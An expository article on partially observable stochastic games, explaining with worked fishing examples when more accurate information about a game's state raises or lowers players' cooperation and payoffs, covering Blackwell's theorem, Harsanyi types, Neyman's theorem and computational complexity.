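# Does Seeing the State of a Game Imperfectly Help or Harm Cooperation and Decision-Makers?

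## Games with a changing state that players see only in part

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Players often don't know what situation they are in, though much of game theory assumes they do. For example, two fishers who work the same bay share a stock of fish that neither can count. Every season, each chooses whether to hold back or take as much as the boat will carry, and their choices together affect how many fish there are next season. The state of this game is the condition of the stock, which determines what each choice yields this season. An echo sounder would help the fishers estimate it better.

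A sounder that shows fishers how much of a shared stock is left would not obviously leave them better off. A fisher who knows that the stock is low might spare it, or might race the neighbour to catch what remains. One who can't tell might hold back out of caution. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all studied when a clearer view of the state leads players to cooperate more and earn more, and when it does the opposite, but they use different models and different measures of success.

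### The basic games

Suppose first that the stock never changes. If both fishers hold back, each earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, that one earns 4 and the other earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each fisher earns more by overfishing whatever the neighbour does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both would earn more if both held back than if both overfished. If the lone overfisher's payoff is 2 instead of 4, the game becomes a stag hunt. Holding back is now the best reply to a neighbour who holds back, and overfishing is the best reply to one who overfishes, so a fisher has reason to overfish only if they doubt that the neighbour will hold back.

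An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has one equilibrium, in which both players overfish. The stag hunt has three, in which both players hold back, both overfish, or both randomise.

When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, cooperation can be an equilibrium. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next season relative to the present one. A stream of earnings r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth (1 − δ)(r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …), where the factor (1 − δ) puts the total on the same scale as one season's earnings. If each fisher holds back until somebody overfishes, and overfishes ever after, holding back is worth 3. Overfishing first earns 4 now and 1 in every later season, which is worth 4(1 − δ) + δ. Holding back is therefore an equilibrium whenever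 δ is at least 1/3. Overfishing forever is also an equilibrium, at any δ. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, which matters later for how one measures the effect of information.

### Letting the state change

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In a stochastic game, the players meet over many rounds, and the next state depends on the current state, the players' actions, and chance. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state. In a partially observable stochastic game, each player receives an observation that may not reveal the state. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, define such a game by the components in the table below. The right-hand column describes each component for the bay, using invented numbers.

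| Component | Formal meaning | The two fishers |
|---|---|---|
| Players | N decision-makers | Two |
| States | A set S | Plentiful, depleted |
| Actions | A set for each player; all choose at once | Hold back, overfish |
| Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s′): the chance that state s′ follows state s after the joint action a | A plentiful stock stays plentiful with probability 0.9 if both hold back, 0.5 if one does, 0.1 if neither does. A depleted stock recovers with probability 0.5 if both hold back, and otherwise never |
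| Rewards | Rⁱ(s, a, s′): what player i earns | The prisoner's dilemma above when plentiful, half those sums when depleted |
| Observations | A set for each player | The sounder reads "high" or "low" |
| Observation function | Oⁱ(s, o): the chance that player i observes o in state s | The reading matches the stock eight times in ten |

The first five rows make a stochastic game. The last two make it partially observable.

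*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) presents a small, widely used model of a game with a changing state. It has two players and two states. Each state is a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation brings a larger benefit in the better state. Six probabilities describe all the transitions. They give the chance of being in the better state next round after two, one or no players cooperate, starting from either state. With the list (1, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0), for example, players are in the better state only after a round of mutual cooperation. Players who remember only the last round and never randomise have 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies if they see the state, because a strategy must specify an action for each of four past outcomes in each of two states. If they don't see the state, a strategy specifies only four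 actions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies.

The observation function covers two kinds of poor sight. A noisy observation is one that sometimes misleads: there are as many possible readings as states, but the wrong one can come up. A hidden state is one that the player has too few readings to tell apart from another. A fisher with no sounder at all has, in effect, one reading for both states. (Adding more noise to a signal is known as garbling it, the operation behind David Blackwell's ranking of signals from more to less informative.)

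How likely a reading is to be right depends on how the players behave. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the stock is depleted after a "low" reading depends on how often the stock is depleted overall. If it is depleted half the time, a "low" reading from the sounder makes depletion 80% likely. If careful fishing has kept the stock plentiful nine seasons in ten, the same reading makes depletion only about 31% likely. Barfuss and Mann account for this in their model by calculating the long-run frequency of each state from the players' policies.

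The standard method for a single decision-maker who can't see the state is to treat their belief about it as the state and solve the problem as usual. Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, explain why this fails with several decision-makers. Each player observes something different and so holds a different belief. Each must also reason about the others' beliefs, about their beliefs concerning everyone else's, and so on without end. Even when all players share the same payoff, finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, which means the computation can grow exponentially or worse with the size of the game. This is partly why theorists of fully rational play tend to work with simplified games that they can solve, while Barfuss and Mann study simple learners who treat whatever they observe as the true state.

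### Not seeing the stock, and not seeing the neighbour

State uncertainty means not knowing the current condition of the environment, such as the size of a fish stock. Imperfect monitoring means seeing other players' past actions only through a noisy signal, as when a fisher is unsure what a neighbour did last season. Either can occur without the other. A fisher whose echo sounder measures the stock perfectly may have no idea how much another boat caught. Two fishers who land their catch on the same quay may know exactly what each other caught but very little about how many fish remain.

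In practice, state uncertainty and imperfect monitoring of other players' actions are hard to separate. A small catch could mean that the fish stock is low or that a neighbour has broken a promise to fish less, and a fisher who punishes cheating needs to know which. The observation function in the table depends only on the state, so it describes state uncertainty. A modeller can add imperfect monitoring by including last season's actions in the state.

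It also matters who sees the signal. A reading broadcast on the harbour radio is a public signal, because both fishers hear it and each knows the other has heard it. A reading shown only on one boat's screen is a private signal. In Barfuss and Mann's version, each player's reading is drawn separately, so two fishers can get opposite readings of the same stock.

### Not knowing the rules

The fishers might also lack knowledge of the game itself, such as each other's fuel costs or whether the other owns a sounder. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, drew the distinction that game theorists still use. Information is incomplete when players don't know all the rules of the game, including each other's payoffs and how much the others know. It is imperfect when they know the rules but have missed some earlier move, by a player or by chance.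 Chang and White point out that a partially observable stochastic game is, on this usage, one of imperfect information. The fishers in the example have imperfect information because they know every number in the table and lack only a clear view of the stock. If they could see the stock clearly but didn't know the transition probabilities, their information would be incomplete.

Incomplete information had seemed close to unmanageable because it leads to an endless chain of expectations about expectations. Harsanyi's example is two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, but also on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's expectations, and so on.

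Harsanyi solved this problem by representing the players' ignorance as a lottery at the start of the game, in which chance draws a type for each player. A type includes everything particular to that player, such as costs, resources and what the player knows about the others. Each player sees only their own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, which later writers call the common prior. Players use Bayes's rule to form beliefs about the others from those odds and their own type. The lottery also determines their beliefs about each other's beliefs, so nobody has to work these out level by level. Suppose both fishers know that in 40% of such pairs both boats have a sounder, in 40% neither has, and in the remaining 20% one boat has it, with equal odds on which. A fisher with a sounder concludes that the neighbour has one with probability 0.8, and a fisher without one puts the probability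 at 0.2.

The result is a game of complete but imperfect information, to which the ordinary notion of equilibrium applies. The conversion requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, meaning that a single lottery could have produced all of them. Harsanyi acknowledged that in some games no lottery could.

Harsanyi's framework treats what a player knows as part of the player's type, so an analyst can find the value of information by changing only that knowledge, holding the payoffs fixed, and comparing the solutions of the two games. Part I sets out the basic model and does not state whether that value is positive or negative. Part II includes a numerical example in which a player exploits an opponent's mistaken beliefs, which is different from gaining by knowing more.

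### Three yardsticks

The value of information is the outcome with the information minus the outcome without it. Everything then hangs on which outcome one measures.

Kleshnina and colleagues define the value of information as the cooperation rate, or share of cooperative choices, in a population that sees the state minus the rate in one that doesn't. They call a negative value a "benefit of ignorance". Economists more often measure a player's payoff. Because a repeated game can have many equilibria, theorists of repeated games often ask whether better information enlarges or shrinks the whole set of payoffs that equilibria can sustain.

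These can conflict in the same game. Suppose that each season, with even odds, the fish either stay in the bay or are about to migrate out of reach, whatever the fishers do. If the fish stay, the fishers face the original prisoner's dilemma. If the fish are leaving, holding back earns 0 and overfishing earns 1, whatever the neighbour does. Fishers who can't tell which season they are in face the average of the two games. Mutual restraint then earns each of them 1.5 and mutual overfishing earns each 1, while a lone overfisher gets 2.5 and the neighbour gets nothing. This is also a prisoner's dilemma. If δ is at least 2/3, the fishers can sustain restraint in every season by threatening to overfish for ever.

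If both fishers can see whether the fish are leaving, they can hold back when restraint is worthwhile and fish freely when it isn't. The cooperation rate drops from 100% to 50%, but the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. The most that both fishers can earn in equilibrium also rises from 1.5 to 2 each, while the worst equilibrium payoff stays at 1, since overfishing every season remains an equilibrium. The set of equilibrium payoffs doesn't show which equilibrium the fishers will end up in. If getting the sounder led them to switch from restraint to permanent overfishing, each would earn 1 instead of 1.5, even though the best available equilibrium had improved.

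### Who gets the information, and who knows it

The same fact can be worth quite different amounts depending on how it reaches the players. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, separate four situations. Nobody learns the state, or both players do, or one player learns it and both know who did, or one learns it secretly, with the other unaware that this has happened. (They call the third case "private" information, which is confusing, because a secret is private too. "Openly informed" is clearer.)

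Their game, taken from earlier work by Levine and Ponssard, shows the difference. In a version set in the bay, with numbers that satisfy their conditions, each fisher picks the north or the south bank, and both believe there is a 60% chance that the fish are in the north. If the fish are in the north, two boats there earn 6 each and two boats in the south earn nothing; if the boats split up, the northern one earns 5 and the southern one 3. If the fish are in the south, two boats there earn 5 each and two boats in the north earn 3 each; if they split up, the southern one earns 6 and the northern one nothing. A fisher who knows where the fish are does best to go there, whatever the other does.

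| Who learns where the fish are | Fisher 1 earns | Fisher 2 earns | Value to fisher 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8 | 4.8 | |
| Both | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Fisher 1, openly | 5.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Fisher 1, secretly | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

When neither fisher knows where the fish are, both go north. If fisher 2 knows that fisher 1 is informed, fisher 2 can expect an average of 3.6 from going north (6 if the fish are there, nothing if they aren't) and 3.8 from going south. So fisher 2 goes south, and most of fisher 1's advantage disappears. When the information is secret, fisher 2 still goes north and fisher 1 gets the full benefit. The gap between 0.2 and 1.2 comes entirely from fisher 2 changing course after learning that fisher 1 is informed.

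Strict secrecy fits badly with Harsanyi's common prior, because fisher 2 must give no weight to something that has happened. If fisher 2 thought it 10% likely that the neighbour had bought a sounder, they would be playing another game, somewhere between the last two rows. Teneketzis and Castanon drop the common prior. In their version, the two players disagree about the odds, and each wrongly assumes that the other shares their view. Borm (1988) compared several ways of informing one of two players and found that either player can rank them in any order the definitions allow.

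The baseline also needs to be stated, because whether information helps or harms a player can depend on it. *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games* (Dreef and Borm, 2003) analyzes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where chance picks one of two payoff tables. The first player's expected payoff is 2.5 if neither player knows which table applies, about 2.79 if only she knows, 1.86 if only her opponent knows, and 2.14 if both know. Learning the table therefore raises her expected payoff by about 0.29 if her opponent already knows it, but lowers it by about 0.36 if neither knew and both learn it together.

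Players can also get information from an outsider who chooses what to tell them. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study such an outsider, whom they call the maven, who knows something relevant to the game but does not play in it. They measure the maven's power by the set of outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing a suitable message.

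## Theorems under which more information cannot hurt

A fisher who works alone can't lose by owning a free echo sounder, because the fisher can ignore any readings that don't help. The statistician David Blackwell developed this observation into an exact theory of when one signal is better than another. With several players the argument can fail, because the others may change what they do once they know that someone has a sounder. It still holds in teams whose members share one payoff, and in two-player zero-sum games where only one player's information improves.

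### A single decision

Suppose a lone fisher must choose between the north and south banks. The fish are in the north with probability 0.6, and the fisher earns 1 by picking the bank with the fish and nothing otherwise. With no other information, the best choice is north, which earns 0.6 on average. Suppose the fisher also has an echo sounder that indicates the correct bank with probability q, wherever the fish are. The fisher can earn q on average by following it, or still earn 0.6 by ignoring it and going north.

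| Accuracy q | Following the sounder | Ignoring it | Value of the sounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) work through the same problem with even odds, where the value is q − 1/2. They also give the general formula for the value of a signal, E[maxₐ E(u | s)] − maxₐ E(u), where u is the payoff, a the action and s the signal. The first term is the expected payoff when the fisher picks the best action for each reading, and the second is the expected payoff from the best single action for all readings. The difference is never negative, because a fisher who sees the signal can still choose the same action every time.

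Garbling a signal means randomly replacing its readings, with probabilities that depend on the reading but not on the true state. Suppose a deckhand misreports an 80%-accurate sounder one time in four. The skipper then hears the correct bank with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If each signal is written as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each reading, signal P is a garbling of signal Q if P = QM for some matrix M with non-negative entries and rows that each sum to 1. A single reading is also a garbling of two independent readings, because anyone who has both can ignore the second.

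*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on a pair of signals: (1) the second signal is a garbling of the first; (2) every decision strategy achievable with the second is achievable with the first; and (3) every decision-maker who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever their prior beliefs and payoffs.

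As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, if adding noise to one signal produces a second, someone with the first can always do as well as someone with the second by adding the noise themselves and then using the same decision rule. The converse, that the second signal must be better for some decision if no added noise could turn the first into it, is much harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it only for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

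Many pairs of signals have no ranking. Suppose the stock is equally likely to be plentiful or depleted. Sounder A always reads "low" over a depleted stock and half the time over a plentiful one. Sounder B never reads "low" over a plentiful stock and does so only half the time over a depleted one. Neither is a garbling of the other. If fishing a plentiful stock gains 1 and fishing a depleted one loses 10, A is worth 0.25 and B is worth nothing, because only a "high" from A makes it safe to fish. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1, B is worth 0.25 and A is worth nothing.

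### Decisions over many seasons

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a partially observable stochastic game with one player. The player's belief, the probability they assign to each state, contains everything useful in their past observations.

Suppose the fish now stay at the same bank from one season to the next with probability 0.9, and the 80%-accurate sounder is the fisher's only evidence. The fisher starts with a belief of 0.6 that the fish are at the north bank. A "north" reading raises this to 0.86. The fish may move before the next season, so the belief falls to 0.79 before the new reading arrives. If that reading is "south", the belief falls to 0.48, and the fisher should go south by a narrow margin. A "south" reading in the first season would have lowered the belief from 0.6 to 0.27.

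To find the best plan, the fisher works backwards from the last season. Write V₍ₜ₎(b) for the most that a player with belief b can expect over t remaining rounds. Then

V₍ₜ₊₁₎(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) V₍ₜ₎(b′) },

where r(b, a) is the expected reward this round, o is the next observation, and b′ is the belief that Bayes's rule gives after action a and observation o.

Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973 that V is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. A complete plan specifies an action after every possible sequence of observations. Its expected payoff is the average of its payoffs from each starting state, weighted by the belief, so with two states it plots as a straight line against the belief. V is the highest of these lines at each belief.

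Information helps because the value of a belief is convex. With one season left, the value of belief b in north is the larger of b and 1 − b. At the start b is 0.6, so the value is also 0.6. The 80%-accurate sounder moves the belief to 0.86 with probability 0.56 and to 0.27 with probability 0.44. The average belief is still 0.6, but the average value rises to 0.8. Spreading out beliefs without changing their average never lowers the average of a convex function.

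The argument so far covers one extra reading, but repeating the garbling in every round extends it to compare a hidden state with one the player always sees. A fisher who can see where the fish are could make up a reading each season that is wrong one time in five, then follow the plan that was best with the real sounder. This would earn the same on average, so the best plan with a visible state earns at least as much as the best plan with a hidden one.

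### Teams

Suppose two boats pull one net between them and share the catch equally. Each fisher earns 10 if both boats go to the bank where the fish are, 4 if both go to the other bank, and nothing if they separate. The fish are at the north bank with probability 0.6, and the fishers can't talk at sea. If neither knows where the fish are, they should both go north, which earns each 7.6 on average. If both know, each earns 10.

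If only fisher 1 knows where the fish are, following them would lower each fisher's average to 6, because fisher 2 stays in the north and fisher 1 would be alone whenever the fish were in the south. The best joint plan is for fisher 1 to ignore the information, so each still averages 7.6. More information never makes a team's best plan worse, because the team can always keep its old plan.

The guarantee applies only to the best plan. If both fishers know where the fish are but each expects the other to go to the wrong bank, neither gains by going to the correct one alone, so both going to the wrong bank is also an equilibrium. Each then earns 4, less than when neither knew where the fish were.

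Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya extended Blackwell's ranking to two-player teams. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) extended it, in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, to teams of any size and a continuum of states. They use a "correlated" garbling, in which the noise added to one member's signal may depend on the noise added to another's.

The result also holds for some games without a shared payoff. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, consider games in which one combination of payoffs is best for every player. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome, and that no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. The fishers' stag hunt has such a combination, reached when both show restraint, but the prisoner's dilemma does not, because each fisher would do best by overfishing while the other holds back.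 They also show that, for any set of feasible payoffs without such a combination, some game with that set has a player who strictly prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under finer information.

### Zero-sum games

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, each player's value is the most they can guarantee themselves on average, however well the opponent plays. The minimax theorem implies that the opponent can keep them from averaging more than that. If one player learns something and the opponent learns nothing new about the state, the first player can still use every plan they had before, and each plan still guarantees what it did, so their value can't fall.

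Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel warn that this reasoning differs from the lone fisher's. Ignoring a signal leaves a lone fisher's situation unchanged, but a player who ignores one may face an opponent who has already changed strategy. The guarantee still holds because it covers every strategy the opponent might adopt.

Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, calculated the value of such information in a pricing contest, and published the theory in a journal as *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* (1976). One firm, the leader, sets a high or low price for a new product. Its rival sees that price and then sets its own. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. The two firms' profits total 9 in a good market and 6 in a bad one, whatever the prices, so one firm's gain is the other's loss. The leader's share is as follows.

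| Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's profit, bad market | Leader's profit, good market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5 | 5 |
| Low | High | 1 | 6 |
| High | Low | 3 | 4 |
| High | High | 2 | 7 |

If neither firm knows the state of the market, the leader can expect to earn 3.5. Suppose the leader buys a market study, and the rival knows this but can't read it. If the leader sets a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one, the rival can infer the state of the market from the price. The leader then earns 5 or 2, which still averages 3.5.

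The leader does better by hiding part of what it knows. It should set a low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. The rival then infers that a good market is 80% likely if it sees a low price, and that a bad market is 75% likely if it sees a high one. In both cases the rival is indifferent between its two replies. The leader's expected profit rises to about 4.05, so the study is worth about 0.55 to the leader. If both firms could read the study, it would be worth nothing to the leader. If the leader could read it without the rival suspecting, then with the same table of profits the leader's expected profit would be 4.5 and the study would be worth 1.

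The guarantee covers only a player's own information. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example with two equally likely states in which each player chooses one of two options. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 in state 1 if both choose the first option, and in state 2 if their choices match. The game is worth 1/3 to player 1 if neither knows the state, 1/2 if only player 1 knows it, and 1/4 if both do. Player 1 does worse when player 2 also knows the state because player 2 can then avoid the first option in state 1 and lose nothing.

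They also prove that these effects have almost no general limits. When only one player receives information, the value never falls as the information becomes finer, but it can rise by any pattern of amounts. When both players receive the same information, the value can rise and fall any number of times. A companion paper, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003), studies long repeated games in which one player receives a signal before play begins. It shows that one signal is better than another for that player in all such games exactly when the first is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

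Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel study zero-sum games between two teams. If the members of a team can coordinate using a shared random draw, more information can't hurt their team.

Their counterexample shows that more information can hurt both sides when the contest is not zero-sum. Two sides try to guess a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A side that guesses u when the other guesses v loses 2(x − u)² + (u − v)², unless the other side has guessed x exactly, in which case it loses (x − u)² + 2. If neither side knows x, both guess 1/2 and lose 1/6 on average. If both know x, both guess it and lose 2. They would do better by agreeing to ignore x, but no such agreement is an equilibrium. If one side sticks to 1/2, the other's best reply is to guess somewhere between 1/2 and x, and successive best replies move both guesses towards x.

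### Neyman's objection to the comparison

Economists who say that information can hurt the player who receives it usually compare the equilibria of two games, one in which the player is uninformed and one in which the player is informed and everyone knows it. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that this comparison changes both what the player knows and what the others know about the player. Neyman instead put both situations inside one larger game, in which the others can't tell whether the player is informed. If only that player's information improves, the player can't be worse off at equilibrium.

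In the two-bank game from Teneketzis and Castanon, for example, there is a probability r that fisher 1 knows where the fish are. Fisher 2 knows r but not whether fisher 1 is informed, and goes north if r is below 3/4 and south if it is above.

| Fisher 2's estimate r | Fisher 1 earns if informed | Fisher 1 earns if uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Above 3/4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

In each row, the informed fisher earns more. This has to be so, because fisher 2 behaves the same way in both cases and an informed fisher 1 could always act as if uninformed. Fisher 1 earns less further down the table, where fisher 2 thinks it more likely that fisher 1 is informed, and loses most when actually uninformed.

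More information can still hurt a player, but Neyman's theorem shows that the harm comes from other players knowing about it. A fisher deciding whether to install a sounder on an open deck therefore has to consider both the benefit of the information and how the neighbours will respond when they see the device. The theorem applies only to a change in one player's information, so it doesn't settle what happens when everyone learns something together.

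### What partial observation costs in computation

The theorems compare the best possible plans without accounting for how hard those plans are to find. For problems with fewer rounds than states, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) measures this difficulty by how hard it is to decide whether any plan reaches a given total reward.

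| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One decision-maker, visible state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One decision-maker, hidden state | PSPACE-complete: probably much harder |
| Two or more teammates with separate observations | NEXP-complete: no polynomial-time method exists |

The last row holds even if the teammates' observations would together reveal the state exactly, because the difficulty comes from each teammate having to act on their own observations alone. In the proof, each of two teammates receives the location of one square on a huge board and must name a tile for it. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board.

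*Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) studies two-player games in which one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it. The first player cannot randomise. If that player sees only part of the state and the opponent sees everything, a winning strategy needs memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the game. If instead the first player sees everything and the opponent sees only part, the first player can win from more states, but the memory required can grow as a tower of exponentials.

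*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) presents the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for these games. Players with different observations have no shared belief to plan from, so the algorithm gives each player a belief about the state and the other players' future plans. It builds plans backwards from the last round. For each added round, it lists every plan that is one round longer and discards any that the player could replace without loss under every possible belief. Discarding one player's plans leaves the others with fewer possibilities to consider, so the algorithm rechecks each player's plans until it can discard no more. If the players share a payoff, the algorithm keeps at least one best joint plan. In other games it usually leaves many plans and doesn't choose among them.

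Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) tested the algorithm on two devices that share a broadcast channel, in a symposium paper with the same title. If both devices transmit at once, their messages collide. They earn 1 for each message that gets through, and each receives only a noisy indication of whether a message got through. Without pruning, each device has 2 possible plans for one round, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. An unpruned search ran out of memory after three rounds. The algorithm completed four, keeping about 1% of the plans, and found a pair of plans that earned 3.89 out of a possible 4 when both devices started with a message to send.

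Kleshnina and colleagues cite Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein as evidence that incomplete information can benefit decision-makers, but the work doesn't support this. The symposium paper does not compare players who see more with players who see less, and the abstract of the conference paper reports only the algorithm and its properties. In the broadcast test, the devices share a payoff, so seeing more could not have lowered the reward from their best joint plan. The other study that Kleshnina and colleagues cite for the claim, by Barfuss and Mann, makes that comparison, but for simple learners rather than players with optimal plans.

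### What the theorems assume

The lone decision-maker must know how reliable the signal is. Suppose the first fisher believes a sounder is 80% accurate when it is 55% accurate. The fisher will follow it and earn 0.55, but would have earned 0.6 by always going north. The decision-maker must also be able to remember past readings, work out the best response to them and carry it out, without reducing the payoff by doing so. Learners with little memory may not manage this, and some do better with a coarser view of the state.

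The theorems are about payoffs, so cooperation can still fall when they hold. It fell when the two fishers could see that the fish were about to leave. A single owner of both boats would also stop holding back in those seasons.

With several players, the theorems also require that the players either agree, at least on which outcome is best, or have completely opposed interests. The fishers' prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition.

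## Theorems under which more information hurts in one-off games

When players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, free and accurate information about the state can leave all of them worse off. This can happen even in a game they play only once, where nobody can punish cheating later.

### A temptation that ignorance hides

Suppose an outside buyer visits the bay in half of all seasons. As before, two fishers who hold back earn 3 each, two who overfish earn 1 each, and a fisher who holds back alone earns nothing. A fisher who overfishes alone earns 4 if the buyer comes, but only 1 otherwise, because the surplus rots. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with the buyer (state P) and a stag hunt without the buyer (state H). The fishers meet for one season and choose before any buyer appears.

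| One fisher's choice | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Overfish, state P | 4 | 1 |
| Overfish, state H | 1 | 1 |
| Overfish, state unknown | 2.5 | 1 |

Overfishing earns 1 more than holding back, except when the state is H and the neighbour holds back, in which case it earns 2 less. Let x be the probability of this exception. The average gain from overfishing is then (1 − x) − 2x = 1 − 3x, so a fisher should hold back whenever x is at least 1/3.

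If neither fisher knows the state and each expects the other to hold back, x is 1/2. Holding back is therefore an equilibrium, and each earns 3.

If both players know the state, x is 0 in state P, so both overfish and earn 1. In state H, both can hold back and earn 3. Their average payoff is 2.

If only fisher 1 knows the state, fisher 1 overfishes in state P and holds back in state H. Fisher 2 still faces an x of 1/2, so holds back in both. Fisher 1 earns 4 and fisher 2 earns nothing in state P, and each earns 3 in state H.

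| Who knows the state | Fisher 1 earns | Fisher 2 earns | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Only fisher 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 75% |

The fishers would both like to ignore what they know, but neither can rely on the other to do so. When the state is unknown, each fisher expects 3 from holding back and 2.5 from overfishing. Once they see that the buyer has come, overfishing yields 4 and holding back yields 3, so each gains by breaking a promise to hold back whether or not the buyer comes.

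Choosing whether to find out the state is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the neighbour does, a fisher who finds out gains 0.5 (3.5 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1.5) and the neighbour loses 1.5. If both find out, each gets 2, instead of the 3 each would get if neither did. This is consistent with Neyman's theorem, which covers a change in only one player's information.

The cooperation rate also halved in the earlier example of the migrating fish, but there the fishers earned more once they could see the state. Restraint was useless in the seasons when the fish were leaving, so the fishers lost nothing by giving it up. In the P/H game, mutual restraint is worth as much in state P as in state H, so its collapse in state P only lowers their earnings. The condition that Scarsini and colleagues found, under which information can't hurt anyone, fails here only because a lone overfisher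 earns 4 in state P. If that payoff were 2, mutual restraint would be the best outcome for both fishers in both states, and knowing the state would not make the best equilibrium worse.

The comparisons above are between the best equilibria. Overfishing is the best reply to overfishing in both states, so there is also an equilibrium in which both fishers always overfish and get 1 each, however much they know about the state. Two fishers who would have overfished anyway cannot lose by learning the state, and might gain.

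They might well gain, because ignorance makes restraint riskier. A fisher who doesn't know the state should hold back only if the neighbour is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A fisher who knows that the state is H needs a probability of only one-third. If each fisher simply treats the neighbour's choice as a coin toss, uninformed fishers will overfish and earn 1 each. Informed fishers will overfish in state P and hold back in state H, and earn 2 on average. So the theorem about best equilibria says that information costs each fisher 1, and this rougher but quite plausible rule of behaviour says that it gains them 1. (Simple learning algorithms can face the same dilemma, and they need not settle on the best equilibrium either.)

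### Adding noise

Now suppose each fisher receives a private tip about whether the buyer will come. Each tip is wrong with probability v, independently of the other.

After a tip that the state is P, the probability of H is v. If v is below 1/3, x is also below 1/3, so a fisher who gets this tip should overfish whatever the neighbour does. If v is at least 1/3 and the neighbour always holds back, x is also at least 1/3, so always holding back is an equilibrium and each fisher earns 3 again.

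If v is below 1/3, the fishers do best by following their tips. A tip that the state is H is right with probability 1 − v, and if it is right, the neighbour's tip agrees with probability 1 − v. So x = (1 − v)², which is above 1/3 when v is below about 0.42. Each fisher earns 2 − 1.5v(1 − v) on average, or 1.76 when v is 0.2.

The result is different if both fishers hear one public tip.

| Chance that a tip is wrong | Each earns, private tips | Each earns, one public tip |
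|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With a public tip, the fishers always make the same choice. In either state, they earn 3 each when they both hold back and 1 each when they both overfish, so a wrong tip doesn't lower their average payoff. With private tips, one fisher sometimes holds back while the other overfishes. When v is 0.2, this happens 32% of the time. The two then average 1.25 each instead of 2, which accounts for the whole loss of 0.24.

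A little noise therefore hurts because the tips are private, while a lot of noise helps because the fishers don't trust their tips enough to act on them. The change is abrupt, so if better equipment cut the error rate of both private tips from 35% to 30%, the most each fisher could earn in equilibrium would drop from 3 to 1.69.

The cooperation rate does not show all of this, because small amounts of noise do not change it. Each tip points to H half the time, so a fisher who follows the tips holds back half the time at every error rate in the first four rows.

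### When others react to an informed player

In the P/H game, a fisher who is the only one to learn the state always gains, but in some other games learning the state leaves that player worse off. Levine and Ponssard pointed out in 1977 that more information need not raise a player's payoff when the game isn't zero-sum. In their two-bank game, a small change to the numbers turns the gain from information into a loss.

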